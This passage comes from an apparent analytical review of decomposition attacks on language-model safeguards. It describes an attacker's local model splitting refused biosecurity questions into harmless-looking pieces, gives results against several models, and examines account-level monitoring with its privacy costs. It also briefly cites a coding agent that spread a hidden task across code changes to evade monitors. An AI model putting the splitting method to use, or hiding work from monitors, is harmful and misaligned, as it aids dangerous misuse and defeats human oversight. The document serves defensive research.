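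The argument also assumes that the user knows $S$ and what to ask for. The paper suggests that a user may sometimes learn the structure from the model, but a question about how the parts of something forbidden fit together is easier to flag than questions about the individual parts.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether another model could supply the missing structure. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a small model that has no safeguards and that the attacker runs locally. The small model split each task into harmless-looking questions, sent them to the strong model and assembled the answers. The tasks were 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, chosen because small models usually got them wrong and well-guarded models refused them. The table shows the share answered correctly.

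| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split, with a specially trained small model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones in the basic version of the attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions directly, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting. The special training used only harmless questions, so the small model learned from it how to divide a problem but not the dangerous subject itself.

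These results weaken the assumption that the attacker must already know the structure, but they don't remove it, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a real project. The comparison with direct requests also exaggerates the gain, because a refusal scores zero, whereas a local model that always picks an option gets some questions right by guessing. The fairer baseline is the small model's score on its own, which was close to chance.

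An operator can do more about the assumption of separate contexts than about the others. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users. For a secret, access control is the stronger measure. If the front-desk assistant can't look up the door code until a visitor has signed in as an employee, no number of anonymous conversations will extract it. General knowledge that a model learned in training is harder to protect this way, so monitoring is the remaining option.

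### Detection across an account's conversations

Brown and colleagues describe a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for help with cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do. Brown and colleagues also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as evidence that attackers divide tasks in practice. In such cases, a provider has little to act on if it judges each request alone, but it may find a pattern by linking the requests to one account.

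Given one question at a time, Llama Guard 3 distinguished pieces of the refused biosecurity questions from pieces of ordinary biology questions with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

The researchers then tried to classify users. A first version read a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100 of them. It worked when about half of the queries were harmful, but an attacker could push the evidence out of the window with harmless ones. Their second version works as follows:

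1. The trained Llama Guard scores every query from an account.
2. The system keeps the 30 queries with the highest scores, from any conversation and however old they are.
3. At each new query, a classifier reads the stored queries together and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If it flags the user, the system denies all further requests.

With Llama 3 70B as the final classifier, AUROC rose from 0.71 when classifying single queries to 0.86 when classifying users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model made better use of the combined evidence, though it started from a lower score.

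The system keeps the queries with the highest scores instead of the latest ones, so harmless queries no longer push harmful ones out of the record. But as the share of harmful queries fell, false positives rose considerably for every classifier the researchers tested. The method also depends on the first score. If a piece of a split request looks exactly like an ordinary question, it is no more likely than any other question to enter the record. This first step therefore has the same weakness as message-level rails when a request is split perfectly.

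The researchers built each artificial user from between 10 and 400 randomly drawn queries, so the histories lack the habits and changes of subject of a real account. An AUROC of 0.86 is also far too low for a service with very rare attacks to deny anyone access automatically. The result is more promising as a way to choose accounts for review.

Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked the suspicious build-up caught it.

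Account-level detection fails if the attacker uses several accounts that the provider can't connect. It also fails if the attacker uses several models, because no provider sees the whole attack. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the small model on the attacker's own computer receives the harmful goal, plans the questions and assembles the result, so the provider of the strong model receives only the questions. If the attacker divides those questions between two providers, each receives only some of them.

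### What a longer record costs users

A record of 30 queries per account is small, but it contains the most alarming things each person has typed. A pharmacist's record may include questions about lethal doses, and an abuse victim's may include questions about a violent partner. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the other 9,999 records describe people who have done nothing wrong. A leak would expose all of them, and people who know about the record may avoid asking questions they need answered.

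Shen and colleagues advise operators to use privacy-preserving practices for retention, access and consent, but they don't propose a retention period. Brown and colleagues varied how many queries a user had sent, but not how long ago the user had sent them, so their results can't show how much recall an operator would gain by keeping data for a year instead of a month.

An operator with a few specific rules can avoid most of this problem by storing events instead of text. Six yes-or-no entries protect the door code across conversations and reveal little about the visitor, and the operator can delete them whenever the code changes. A broad policy on dangerous knowledge needs the text, because nobody can list all the relevant events beforehand. There, the operator can keep text from unflagged accounts for a short fixed period and restrict who may read it. Longer storage is easier to justify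 for accounts that a person has reviewed and found suspicious. This arrangement will miss an attacker who waits longer than the short period between pieces, but an operator has a weak case for keeping everyone's text longer without evidence that such attacks occur on the service.
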